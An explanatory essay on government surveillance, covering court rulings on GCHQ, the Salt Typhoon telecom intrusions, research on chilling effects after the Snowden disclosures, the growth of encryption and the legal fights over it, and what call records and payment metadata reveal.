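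The judges unanimously found that the British system had violated the right to privacy because it lacked three such safeguards. A government minister, rather than a body independent of the government, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not state which categories of selector GCHQ would use. Analysts could add selectors tied to a particular person, such as an email address, without prior internal approval. The court also found a violation of freedom of expression, because the system did too little to protect journalists' confidential material. It accepted Britain's rules for receiving intelligence from foreign agencies such as the NSA by twelve votes to five.

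The court declined to assume that collecting metadata is less intrusive than collecting content, because bulk metadata can reveal a person's contacts, movements and habits. This matters for systems like Tempora, which keep metadata much longer than content.

The ruling had limited practical effect. It concerned a law from 2000 that Parliament had already replaced in 2016. The newer law requires a judge to approve ministers' warrants. Britain had to correct some remaining faults but could continue intercepting traffic in bulk.

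### Salt Typhoon: watching without jurisdiction

The NSA can compel American carriers to cooperate, and GCHQ can do the same at British landing points. In the autumn of 2024, American newspapers reported that hackers had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other US carriers. American officials attributed the intrusion to China, and Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. The group had neither legal authority over the carriers nor physical access to their equipment, which are the two forms of jurisdiction in Farrell and Newman's account.

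The hackers also reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires American carriers to be able to intercept a customer's calls when a court orders it. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed in November 2024 that the hackers had copied some information about requests made under court orders. A list of tapped numbers is valuable to a foreign intelligence service even without recordings, because it may show which of its agents are under suspicion. The public record does not establish whether the hackers also used the equipment to start their own taps. Intruders had done so at Vodafone Greece in 2004 and 2005, using the network's interception software to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

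By the end of 2024, the White House counted nine American carriers among the victims. Officials believed the hackers had taken the call records of a large number of people, many in and around Washington, and had accessed the calls or texts of a much smaller group, probably fewer than 150. Their targets included phones used by Donald Trump and JD Vance during the election campaign. At one carrier, a single administrator's account gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

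Investigators learned in 2025 that the campaign went well beyond telephone companies. In August the FBI said the group had hit at least 200 American organisations and had been active in about 80 countries. That month, agencies from 13 countries published a joint technical account that linked the activity to three Chinese technology companies. The hackers had mostly exploited known router flaws for which fixes already existed. They then changed the routers' settings to keep their access and, in some cases, to copy traffic and send it elsewhere. China denies involvement.

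Hacking gave Salt Typhoon some of the access that a legal order gives the NSA, but the hackers had to hide, were limited to what they could reach, and risked losing that access once someone noticed. They still appear to have gone undetected for a year or more. With control of a router, they could presumably have stopped its traffic too, but an outage would have prompted the carrier's engineers to look for the cause.

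In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American carriers, ruled that the 1994 law obliged them to secure their networks against such intrusions. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling that November by two votes to one, calling it unlawful and ineffective and pointing to the carriers' voluntary improvements. AT&T and Verizon said at the end of 2024 that their networks were secure again, but Senator Maria Cantwell has complained that they would not give her the security assessments that might confirm it. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Salt Typhoon had also got into email systems used by staff of several House of Representatives committees.

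## Self-censorship under known surveillance

A *chilling effect* is a change in lawful behaviour caused by the belief that someone may be watching. It is closer to Foucault's Panopticon than anything in Farrell and Newman's theory. Unlike Tempora or PRISM, it doesn't require the watcher to collect anything. Drivers slow down for an empty speed-camera housing if they think there is a camera inside, but they don't slow down for a working camera they don't know about, even though it records their speeding.

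People who know they may be watched censor themselves out of ordinary caution. Suppose reading a web page is worth *v* to someone, she thinks the chance of getting into trouble for it is *p*, and the trouble would cost her *h*. She reads the page only if *v* is greater than *p* × *h*. News of a surveillance program raises *p* for everyone who hears it. If satisfying her curiosity about dirty bombs is worth ten cents and the trouble would cost $10,000, any perceived risk above one in 100,000 would stop her. Someone who badly needs the information will probably read the page anyway.

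Legal scholars disagree about what people fear when they censor themselves under surveillance. In his classic 1978 account, Frederick Schauer emphasised prosecution under vague laws, while Daniel Solove includes embarrassment and being labelled a deviant by officials. American courts have been sceptical of claims that surveillance causes self-censorship. In February 2013, four months before the Snowden disclosures, the Supreme Court treated the harms of self-censorship as self-inflicted and refused to let people sue over them. Evidence that surveillance measurably changes behaviour therefore became valuable to anyone challenging it.

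### Page views and searches after June 2013

The disclosures created a natural experiment because the public suddenly learned of surveillance that had been going on for years. Any immediate change in behaviour would be due to people knowing about the surveillance rather than to the surveillance itself.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose them by matching the terrorism keywords on a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views were 19 percent lower after June 2013 than before. To separate a sudden fall from a longer trend, he fitted the equation

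views = *a* + *b*·(month) + *c*·(1 from June 2013, 0 before) + *d*·(months since June 2013),

in which *c* is the immediate change and *d* is the change in the monthly trend. He left out the article on Hamas, whose readership jumped during two wars in Gaza. The other 47 articles lost about 694,000 monthly views at once, and a trend of rising readership turned into a decline. With Hamas included, the immediate fall is larger but the change in trend is no longer statistically significant.

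| Wikipedia articles | Immediate change, June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | −24% | Yes |
| 30 of these, rated most privacy-sensitive | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison group. Views of the 30 most sensitive articles fell 24 points more than views of articles on infrastructure, but only 11 points more than views of Wikipedia as a whole and 7 points more than views of articles on security agencies. When Penney corrects for similarity between neighbouring months, the gap with the security agency articles widens to 18 points. But he ran a separate regression for each group, which doesn't test whether the groups differ.

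Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had earlier studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. Independent raters scored each term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and for other kinds of sensitivity. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, people searched less for terms they thought might cause such trouble. Penney puts the fall at 5 percent. In a note published by Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker said she saw many reasons to expect no effect, including that few people might be interested in the revelations.

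Priceonomics reports that Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches such as "escorts", although people elsewhere did. The American pattern suggests a specific fear of the government, since a general worry about privacy should have reduced embarrassing searches too. It is less clear why people elsewhere searched less for escorts. The drop in Americans' searches for forbidden words was also small, and StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it "a wild exaggeration" to claim that they had stopped making them.

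### Was it the surveillance or the news?

Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, and public interest in terrorism would have faded over the following weeks even if Snowden had stayed silent. Paid experts argued over this rival explanation when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over Upstream. Penney gave evidence for the foundation, and the Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond.

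Salzberg (2019) pointed out in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that total views of the 47 articles peaked in April, before the disclosures. With the Hamas article included, 35 of the 48 articles got the most views in a month before May 2013. He also moved the break in the equation one month earlier and found that the altered model "proved" a reversal in May just as readily. He objected that views of the comparison articles, unlike those of the terrorism articles, had not been rising before June 2013, so the comparison articles were a poor guide to what would have happened without the disclosures.

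Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, responded by testing which break fits best. He repeatedly left out one month, fitted the model to the rest, and compared breaks in March, April, May and June. June fitted best in 46 of 48 comparisons. He also complained that Salzberg had used as examples the articles on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which raised few privacy concerns. Views of the four most sensitive articles, including those on car bombs and improvised explosive devices, rose until June and then fell.

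Salzberg's count of peaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because one news event can determine an article's best month even if surveillance later reduces its readership. Penney's test is good evidence against the claim that a break in any other month would fit equally well. But the 48 comparisons use overlapping sets of articles, and a sharp break in June may fit better than one in April even if the real cause was a gradual loss of interest.

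Summer may also have caused the drop, since many students stop using Wikipedia for coursework in June. Salzberg noted a trough in the summer of 2012 as well. Penney replied that there was no reason to expect people to read about terrorism in spring but not in summer. His data contain only one complete summer before the disclosures, too little to settle the question, and the 15 percent fall across Wikipedia suggests a cause other than fear of surveillance.

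The choice of articles is another problem. Penney had 415 people rate the topics, and their concern averaged only about 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, which is unsurprising for keywords like "recruitment" and "Pakistan". If fear caused the fall, the more sensitive articles should have lost a much larger share of their readers. They lost 26 percent, and his figures imply that the remaining articles lost roughly 23. Such a small difference makes it doubtful that surveillance alone cut readership by 20 percent or more. A real but smaller effect, perhaps closer to the 5 percent in the Google study, seems more plausible.

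The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

### How long the effect lasts

Penney suggests that the chill may have been lasting or even permanent, but he acknowledges that data ending in August 2014 can't confirm this. He also describes Sören Preibusch's study of searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, up to January 2014. It found an immediate change that "faded quickly".

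Salzberg added Wikipedia data for 2015 to 2018, when the average article often had as many readers as in the peak months before June 2013. These figures don't show that readers came back, because they include readers on mobile phones and the older figures don't, as Penney noted in reply. For the Hamas article alone, counting mobile readers made a difference of more than 100,000 views in a single month. Preibusch's result is the better reason to doubt a permanent effect, although he warned that relying on Bing might have biased it.

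The Hamas article normally had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 929,000 during the Gaza war of November 2012 and 1.2 million during the war of July 2014, a year after the disclosures. Penney suggests that interest in the war outweighed people's fear of being watched, or that the war attracted readers who knew little about surveillance.

In a 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, the prospect of embarrassing publicity online had little chilling effect on people's behavior. However, participants could choose whether to accept the publicity, so those who did may have been people who would have behaved conventionally anyway. The experiment also tested exposure to the public, which may frighten people less than exposure to a government.

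### What people say they do, and what they tell chatbots

Surveys suggest a far larger effect than the traffic data. In a 2017 survey cited in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Surveillance Impacts Presentation*, 78 percent of American internet users said government surveillance chilled their speech online. That figure is not directly comparable with a fall in page views, because someone who hesitates once a year could truthfully say yes. People also judge their own caution poorly. Many who tell researchers they value their privacy still disclose a great deal, a pattern known as the privacy paradox.

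Survey experiments avoid part of this problem by comparing people who have and haven't just been reminded of surveillance. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to express a view they thought was unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. The experiment measured only stated intentions, since nobody had to post anything.

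Conversations with AI systems ought to be a sensitive test of self-censorship, because people tell chatbots things they would never type into an encyclopedia. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) reports that people who share a chatbot account with friends or relatives soften or delete sensitive questions when they expect the others to look. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) reports concern about companies and governments. Some users of AI companions felt that moderation systems were constantly monitoring them, and one feared being reported for political dissatisfaction.

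Yet worry doesn't always make people say less. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women often considered chatbots riskier than search engines for questions about reproductive health, and some feared prosecution. They still shared more personal detail with chatbots, partly because the chatbots asked follow-up questions and gave tailored answers. In terms of the earlier inequality, a chatbot raises *v* as well as *p*. Feeling listened to may also make people forget about *p*.

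Major American AI companies now have policies for referring some private conversations to the authorities without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) is about this practice. A study comparing what users typed before and after learning of such a policy would be much stronger evidence than interviews, but none seems to have appeared yet.

### Deterring people or learning from them

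Known surveillance can affect millions of people with almost no effort by the watcher, because most of them learn about it from the news. But the watcher has little control over how they change their behavior. Bentham's prisoners knew how to behave because they knew the prison's rules, but a Wikipedia reader doesn't know which articles might attract attention, so her safest response is to avoid the whole subject. She may also read the same material elsewhere, which wouldn't appear in Wikipedia's page counts. After a new national security law in Hong Kong, Twitter users deleted old posts, restricted their accounts and moved away from political subjects, according to research cited in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025). A government may well want this silence, but it doesn't mean that these users support the government.

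To get people to do something in particular, a watcher has to tell them what it wants and usually has to punish some who refuse. Punishment also helps keep people afraid. In Hong Kong, the new law increased the penalties for dissent, whereas the 2013 disclosures changed only what people knew about surveillance. This may be one reason the effect Preibusch measured faded so soon.

The watcher also loses information. Suppose a million people read about explosives in a year, and 100 of them are planning an attack. After the surveillance is disclosed, a quarter of the curious readers stop. If half of the plotters stop too, the watcher sees 50 of them among about 750,000 readers, or one in 15,000 instead of one in 10,000. If only a tenth of the plotters stop, the proportion rises to about one in 8,300, but the watcher still loses sight of ten plotters. Plotters have more to fear than curious readers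 and more reason to read, so it isn't obvious which case is more realistic.

Self-censorship is a worse problem for a government that wants to know what its citizens think, because it hides their views. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* models people who weigh their wish to dissent against the punishment they expect. When surveillance is perfect, whether they speak out depends on how bold they are and no longer on how much they disagree. The government can then identify the boldest people, but it can't tell whether the others are content or furious. The economist Timur Kuran similarly argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that Eastern Europeans had hidden their discontent so well that the 1989 revolutions surprised even governments with large secret police forces.

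A watcher who stays hidden avoids these losses but deters nobody. Some watchers try to get some deterrence while limiting the losses. They admit that they watch but conceal where they look most closely, as the US Treasury does with SWIFT messages.

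## The spread of encryption after the Snowden disclosures

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 2013 most internet traffic was unencrypted, so an agency that copied the data passing through a cable could read much of it. Over the next decade, most websites began to encrypt their connections with visitors, and several large messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys.

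### What travelled in readable form in 2013

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that browsers use, dates from the mid-1990s. Banks and shops relied on it for payments, and Gmail had used it by default since 2010. Yet it accounted for less than 10 percent of all internet traffic in a 2013 measurement cited in *Impact of Evolving Protocols and COVID-19 on Internet Traffic Shares* (2022). Most email also passed between mail servers in readable form, as the computer scientist Stephen Farrell recalls in Farrell, Badii and colleagues' *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (2023). (He is not the Henry Farrell who wrote with Newman.)

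Google encrypted its users' connections to Gmail, but not the private fibre links between its own data centres, over which it copied their mail and documents. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were tapping these links, and Yahoo's, outside the United States. An NSA analyst had drawn a sketch with a smiley face at the point where Google removed the encryption. One document listed 181 million new records in 30 days. The NSA could already demand data from a target's account through PRISM, but the taps supplied data in bulk without an order to the company. Ben Wizner, Snowden's lawyer, describes the tapping in Slashdot's *10 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?* as "breaking in the backdoor".

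### Who holds the keys

When a browser opens an HTTPS page, the browser and server have to agree on a key even though someone may be listening. They usually do this with a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both sides know a prime number *p* and a base *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*^*a* is divided by *p*. The server picks a secret number *b* and sends the remainder when *g*^*b* is divided by *p*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder after dividing by *p*. Both get the remainder of *g*^(*ab*), which becomes the basis of the key. With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, the browser sends 8, the server sends 19, and both get 2.

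Real systems use far larger numbers or a similar calculation on elliptic curves, and nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out *a* from what the browser sends. The server also presents a *certificate*, in which a recognised authority vouches that the server controls the website's address. Without one, an eavesdropper could pose as the site.

With end-to-end encryption, the recipient's phone picks *b*, and the company's server only relays the numbers and the scrambled messages. But the company usually tells each phone which number belongs to which contact, so a dishonest company could substitute its own numbers and read the messages. Users can detect this by comparing codes on their two phones, but few do.

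| Watcher | No encryption | HTTPS only | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable tapper, carrier or Wi-Fi eavesdropper | Everything | Usually the server's name, timing and volume | Usually the server's name, timing and volume |
| Service provider | Everything | Everything | Metadata only |
| Someone who controls a user's device | Everything | Everything | Everything |

HTTPS therefore reduced collection from cables far more than collection from providers. It probably reduced Britain's collection more than that of the United States, because Britain has many cable landings but few large internet companies, while the United States could still order Google or Microsoft to hand over an account's data. With end-to-end encryption, the companies could not hand over message content either.

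### The growth of HTTPS and encrypted messaging

The table combines several measures, so only rows that use the same measure are directly comparable. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) gives the figures for the Japanese link and for February 2017. The other Chrome figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), and the Firefox figures come from Willison (2025).

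| Date | Share using HTTPS | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | about 20% | Web traffic by volume on a Japanese link |
| 2015 | 30–45% | Pages opened in Chrome |
| Start of 2016 | 39% | Firefox traffic |
| January 2017 | about 40% | Web traffic by volume on the same Japanese link |
| February 2017 | 63% | Pages opened in Chrome on Windows, United States |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | Pages opened in Chrome |
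| December 2025 | about 80% | Firefox traffic |

Browsing habits alone can change the measured share of HTTPS. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search Google and visit the same nine unencrypted sites. One opens each site in a new tab and records 10 percent HTTPS, while the other goes back to Google after each site and records about 50 percent.

The gap between the latest Chrome and Firefox figures is harder to explain. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG, 2025) suspects that much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to organisations' internal sites. Chrome's data offer some support, since leaving out private sites raises the HTTPS share on Linux from 84 to nearly 97 percent.

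A few companies accounted for much of the early growth. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) reports that Google and Facebook carried about 65 percent of HTTPS traffic in its 2016 network data. Most small sites had not switched by February 2017, when Felt and colleagues tested roughly a million websites and found that only 10 percent used HTTPS by default.

Messaging changed through even fewer decisions. Apple's iMessage had end-to-end encryption when it launched in 2011. WhatsApp began adding it on Android in November 2014, using the protocol developed for the app Signal, and finished in April 2016, when it had about a billion users, who only had to install an update. Facebook Messenger started making end-to-end encryption the default in December 2023 and was still extending it in 2026, according to Information Age's *Instagram ditches end-to-end encryption*.

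### How much the disclosures caused

James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, said in April 2016 that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. Asked to explain, he said the NSA had forecast in 2013 that encryption would take seven years to reach a level it then reached in three. By that account, it arrived four years early rather than seven, and the forecast could have been wrong for reasons unrelated to Snowden.

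Decisions made soon after the disclosures are better evidence of their effect. According to the Washington Post, Google had approved encrypting its data-centre links in 2012 and sped up the work in June 2013. The Wikimedia Foundation moved up its plans for HTTPS in August 2013, after a leaked NSA slide showed Wikipedia's logo, and completed the switch in 2015. In December 2013 Microsoft's general counsel compared government snooping to an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled and patient hackers, and promised more encryption.

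The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, declared in 2014 that pervasive monitoring was an attack that its designs should counter. It also began work on TLS 1.3, a new version of the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic. Stephen Farrell says a series of flaws in earlier versions was the main reason for that work, but he calls the decision to hide more of the exchange that opens a connection a fairly direct result of the disclosures. His co-author Farzaneh Badii says the disclosures hastened such changes but were not the sole cause.

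These witnesses all had their own interests. American companies feared losing foreign customers and wanted to be seen resisting surveillance, while intelligence officials wanted to show that Snowden had done serious harm. Wizner says officials would privately admit that the disclosures' biggest effect was to make technology companies less cooperative, but he is not a neutral source on what they think.

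There were also several other reasons to encrypt:

- **Free certificates.** Before 2015, certificates were often expensive and mostly required complicated manual work, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025). Let's Encrypt, which ISRG runs, issued its first free, automated certificate in September 2015 and its 100 millionth in June 2017. ISRG's founders had incorporated it in May 2013, a month before the first Snowden story. Its director, Josh Aas, says in *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025) that it "can't claim all the credit".
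- **Cheaper computing.** Facebook found that ordinary processors could encrypt all its traffic without special hardware, according to a statement quoted in *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* (2017).
- **Pressure from Google and browser makers.** Google began giving encrypted sites a very small advantage in search rankings in 2014. Chrome and Firefox started warning about unencrypted password pages in early 2017, and in July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "not secure".
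- **Government policy.** A 2015 White House order moved most federal executive-branch sites to HTTPS, as 18F (2017), a government technology team, reported.
- **Mobile phones.** More people were connecting over Wi-Fi, where anyone nearby could eavesdrop. Phones also moved conversations from text messages to apps, which one company could encrypt for everyone at once.

The disclosures probably mattered most for links that users never see, such as those between data centres or mail servers, where browser warnings and search rankings gave companies no reason to act. More than 90 percent of email between servers is now encrypted in transit. For small websites, free certificates probably mattered more than the disclosures. Felt and colleagues credit these certificates and website-building services such as Squarespace for the growth of HTTPS among less popular sites. They attribute its growth at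 top sites to public demand and new browser features that required HTTPS, and Snowden may well have contributed to that demand.

### Ways around encryption

Agencies can order a provider to surrender its encryption keys. In 2013 the FBI demanded the key that protected all connections to Lavabit, the email service Snowden had used. Its owner eventually handed over the key and shut the service down. Providers can't surrender keys that only their users have, so two GCHQ officials suggested in 2018 that providers could silently add an investigator to an encrypted chat. The encryption would remain intact, but users could no longer trust the app to show who was in the conversation. Technology companies and civil-liberties groups rejected the idea.

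Another method is to hack the phone and read messages after it has decrypted them. In 2019, customers of the Israeli company NSO Group used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to target about 1,400 devices. Flaws like this are expensive. That year a broker offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. An agency can use one flaw against many people, but every use risks alerting the manufacturer, which can then fix it. Hacking therefore suits an agency that already has a list of suspects, but it can't replace a cable tap for finding people the agency has never heard of.

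### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025 the British Home Office secretly gave Apple a *technical capability notice*, which requires a company to maintain the ability to comply with warrants. The order was widely reported to concern Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups, photos and notes. A tribunal later worked from assumed facts in which the order covered iCloud users worldwide. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data*, the authorities would have needed warrants for particular people or investigations and could not have searched everyone's data in bulk.

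Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users that February. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, Apple now keeps the keys to these users' backups, photos and notes, and can hand over the data if it receives a valid legal request. iMessage is still end-to-end encrypted, but an ordinary iCloud backup can contain the key to a user's stored messages. The government now has much of the access it wanted to these users' data, even though Apple says it has never built a backdoor.

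After American objections, the Home Office reportedly replaced the worldwide order with one limited to British users. Apple challenged the new order in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that an order existed and rejected the claim that admitting this would harm national security, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. The order's details remain secret. Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide its secret Apple notice* reports that the parties hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

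### Message scanning in the European Union

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed that authorities should be able to order messaging services, including end-to-end encrypted ones, to look for child sexual abuse material. A provider that can't read messages would have to check them on the user's phone before encryption, a method called *client-side scanning*. Supporters point out that companies otherwise have no way to detect abuse in these messages. Opponents object that the same software could search for any other material a government chose.

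The Danish presidency of the EU's Council, which represents the member states, gave up on compulsory scanning in October 2025, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. A temporary law that let companies scan voluntarily then lapsed in April 2026. Members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 against bringing it back, but rejection required 361 votes, so the law returned in July, as IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension* reports. Parliament secured an exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages. According to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, the exemption also rules out client-side scanning, which the earlier version had allowed.

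The dispute over a permanent law is now mostly about messages that providers can read. The Council wants to let companies scan all users, while Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects (Meister, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, 2026). Talks at the end of September failed to settle this (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). By late November, negotiators had provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the law and planned to meet again on 8 December, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026).

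### Instagram gives up end-to-end encryption

A provider can also restore its own access. Instagram introduced optional end-to-end encryption in 2023 and removed it on 8 May 2026, so its owner, Meta, can again read direct messages. Meta said that very few people had used the encryption, but this is a weak justification because Meta never offered it to everyone and hid the option in each conversation's settings, as MacRumors' *Warning* (2026) points out. The Global Encryption Coalition, whose members include Mozilla, argued that low use was a reason to make encryption the default, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* (2026).

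Police and child-safety groups had long pressed Meta to drop the encryption. An American law that took effect 11 days later requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, which is difficult if they can't see the images. Neither fact proves why Meta acted. Meta still offers end-to-end encryption on WhatsApp and Messenger.

### Storing traffic to decrypt later

An agency can keep encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. Rules leaked in 2013 allowed the NSA to keep encrypted messages for as long as they might help with codebreaking. With older forms of HTTPS, someone who stole a server's long-term key could decrypt years of recorded traffic. A Diffie–Hellman exchange with new secrets *a* and *b* for each connection prevents this, as long as both sides delete the secrets afterwards.

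A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could still calculate *a* from the recorded exchange, using an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. No machine known to the public can do this yet. Suppose information must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and such a computer is *z* years away. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some of the information can be decrypted while it must still be secret. For example, a diplomatic message sent today that must stay secret for 20 years is at risk if such a computer is built in 15 years, even if the diplomats change their encryption tomorrow.

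Decrypting recorded traffic would probably be a bigger obstacle than storing it. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, disks for the 3.5 petabytes a day that Tempora could have retained in 2012 would cost about $26 million a year. But each connection has its own key, so a quantum computer that took an hour per key could decrypt only 24 connections a day, and analysts would have to use metadata to choose which ones.

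Companies have begun to add key exchanges that Shor's algorithm can't break. Signal did so in September 2023, and Chrome and iMessage followed in early 2024. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, reported that more than half of the human web traffic it carried had this protection. The protection doesn't extend to traffic recorded before it was added. Most certificates still use the older mathematics, but replacing them is less urgent because an attacker trying to impersonate a site would need a working quantum computer at the time of the connection.

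## What a hub operator can still observe when traffic is encrypted

Every hub operator needs some information about the traffic to provide its service, and ordinary encryption doesn't hide that information from it. For example, a carrier has to know where to deliver data, and a payment processor has to know which account to charge. How much else an operator can observe depends on who holds the encryption keys and what it can infer from the information it must have.

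### A payment processor, a cloud provider and a carrier

When a customer pays by card, the shop usually encrypts the card details before sending them to its payment processor. Eavesdroppers can't read the details, but the processor, as the intended recipient, decrypts them. It learns the card account, the shop, the amount and the time. It usually doesn't learn which items the customer bought, because it doesn't need to.

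What a processor sees depends partly on design and law. The cryptocurrency Zcash can use mathematical proofs to show that a payment is valid without revealing the parties or the amount. A regulated processor could hardly use this method for all its business, because it has to check customers against sanctions lists.

A cloud provider knows who pays for each account, which machines the customer rents, how long those machines run, and how much data they store and send. Most providers encrypt stored files by default but manage the keys themselves, so the encryption mainly protects against someone stealing a disk. A customer who encrypts files before uploading them, and keeps the keys, can hide their contents from the provider. But a rented machine that searches or edits the files must normally decrypt them in its memory, which the provider's own software could read.

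A network carrier needs the destination address of each *packet*, the small unit in which data travels, and can also see the packet's size and time of arrival. HTTPS hides the content. A virtual private network (VPN) also hides the final destination from the carrier, but the VPN's operator can see it.

Mobile carriers must also know which tower a phone is using. *Socio-Geography of Human Mobility* describes the billing records of 1.3 million phone users in Portugal, which listed the time and length of each call, both parties, and the tower each was using. A tower covered 14 square kilometres on average, but only 0.13 in cities such as Lisbon.

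| Operator | What it sees by default | What encryption can hide from it | What it needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment processor | Payer's account, payee, amount, time | Very little, because it is the intended recipient | Accounts, amount, and details the law requires it to check |
| Cloud provider | Account, resource use, stored files, data in use | Stored files, if the customer keeps the keys; data in use, if hardware also shields the computation | Account, machines rented, running time, volume of storage and traffic |
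| Network carrier | Addresses, timing, volume, usually the server's name, any unencrypted content; on mobile networks, location | Content; the server's name, if browser and website both support this; the final destination, if the user has a VPN | An address to deliver to, timing, volume; on mobile networks, the tower |

### What telephone records reveal

Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, tested how much someone could learn from call records alone. More than 800 volunteers installed an Android app that copied their phone logs. The logs covered over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts (Stanford News, *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information*, 2016), and they included numbers, times and durations, but no content. The app also collected information from the volunteers'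 Facebook accounts so the researchers could check some of their guesses.

Researchers identified the owners of 82 percent of the phone numbers they examined by combining automated searches of Yelp, Google Places and Facebook with manual Google searches and a commercial database, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). *metaphone the sensitivity of telephone metadata* (Mutchler, 2014) reports that an earlier phase of the project identified only 18 percent of 33,688 numbers using free directories alone. A carrier would need to do much less of this work because it already has its own subscribers' names.

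People mostly call businesses near home, so the researchers looked for the largest geographical cluster of businesses in each person's records. This gave the correct current city for 57 percent of participants. A person's most frequent contact was often their partner. Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013) found that among people in a relationship, the partner was the most-called number for over 60 percent and the most-texted for over 70 percent. Such guesses are far better than chance, but they would be a poor basis for action against a particular person.

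Calls to specialised businesses revealed more. One participant had called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another often called a gun dealer that advertised semi-automatic rifles, as well as the support line of a company that made them. The researchers inferred that the first probably had a heart condition and the second probably owned such a rifle. These examples came from a small selection of users, so they don't show how often such inferences are wrong.

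Mayer and colleagues also estimated that an analyst with 18 months of records could reach about 25,000 people from one suspect's number under the NSA's rules at the time. Those rules allowed analysts to examine a suspect's contacts and those people's contacts. The estimate leaves out numbers that people all over the country call, which would otherwise link a suspect to a vast number of strangers.

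### Why a few places or purchases identify someone

Operators often replace names with random codes before they share or analyse their records, but this protects people less than it might seem to. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone locations for 1.5 million people, recorded by the hour and to the nearest antenna. Four random points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 percent of them.

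de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, did the same with three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. They imagine someone looking for a man called Scott, who went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one person in the data visited both on those days, that person is Scott, and the searcher can now see all his other purchases. Four purchases singled out 90 percent of people. Knowing roughly how much each purchase cost increased the risk of identification by 22 percent on average.

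A simple calculation shows why so few points are needed. Suppose there are *N* people in the data, each point matches a fraction *q* of them, and the points are independent. The expected number of other people who match all *k* points is then about

*N*·*q*^*k*.

If each person has a *q* = 1/1,000 chance of matching any given point, and the points are independent, then in a population of a million an average of 1,000 people match one point, one matches two, and 0.001 match three. Real habits are not independent, since neighbours may take the same train and shop at the same supermarket, so identification usually takes another point or two.

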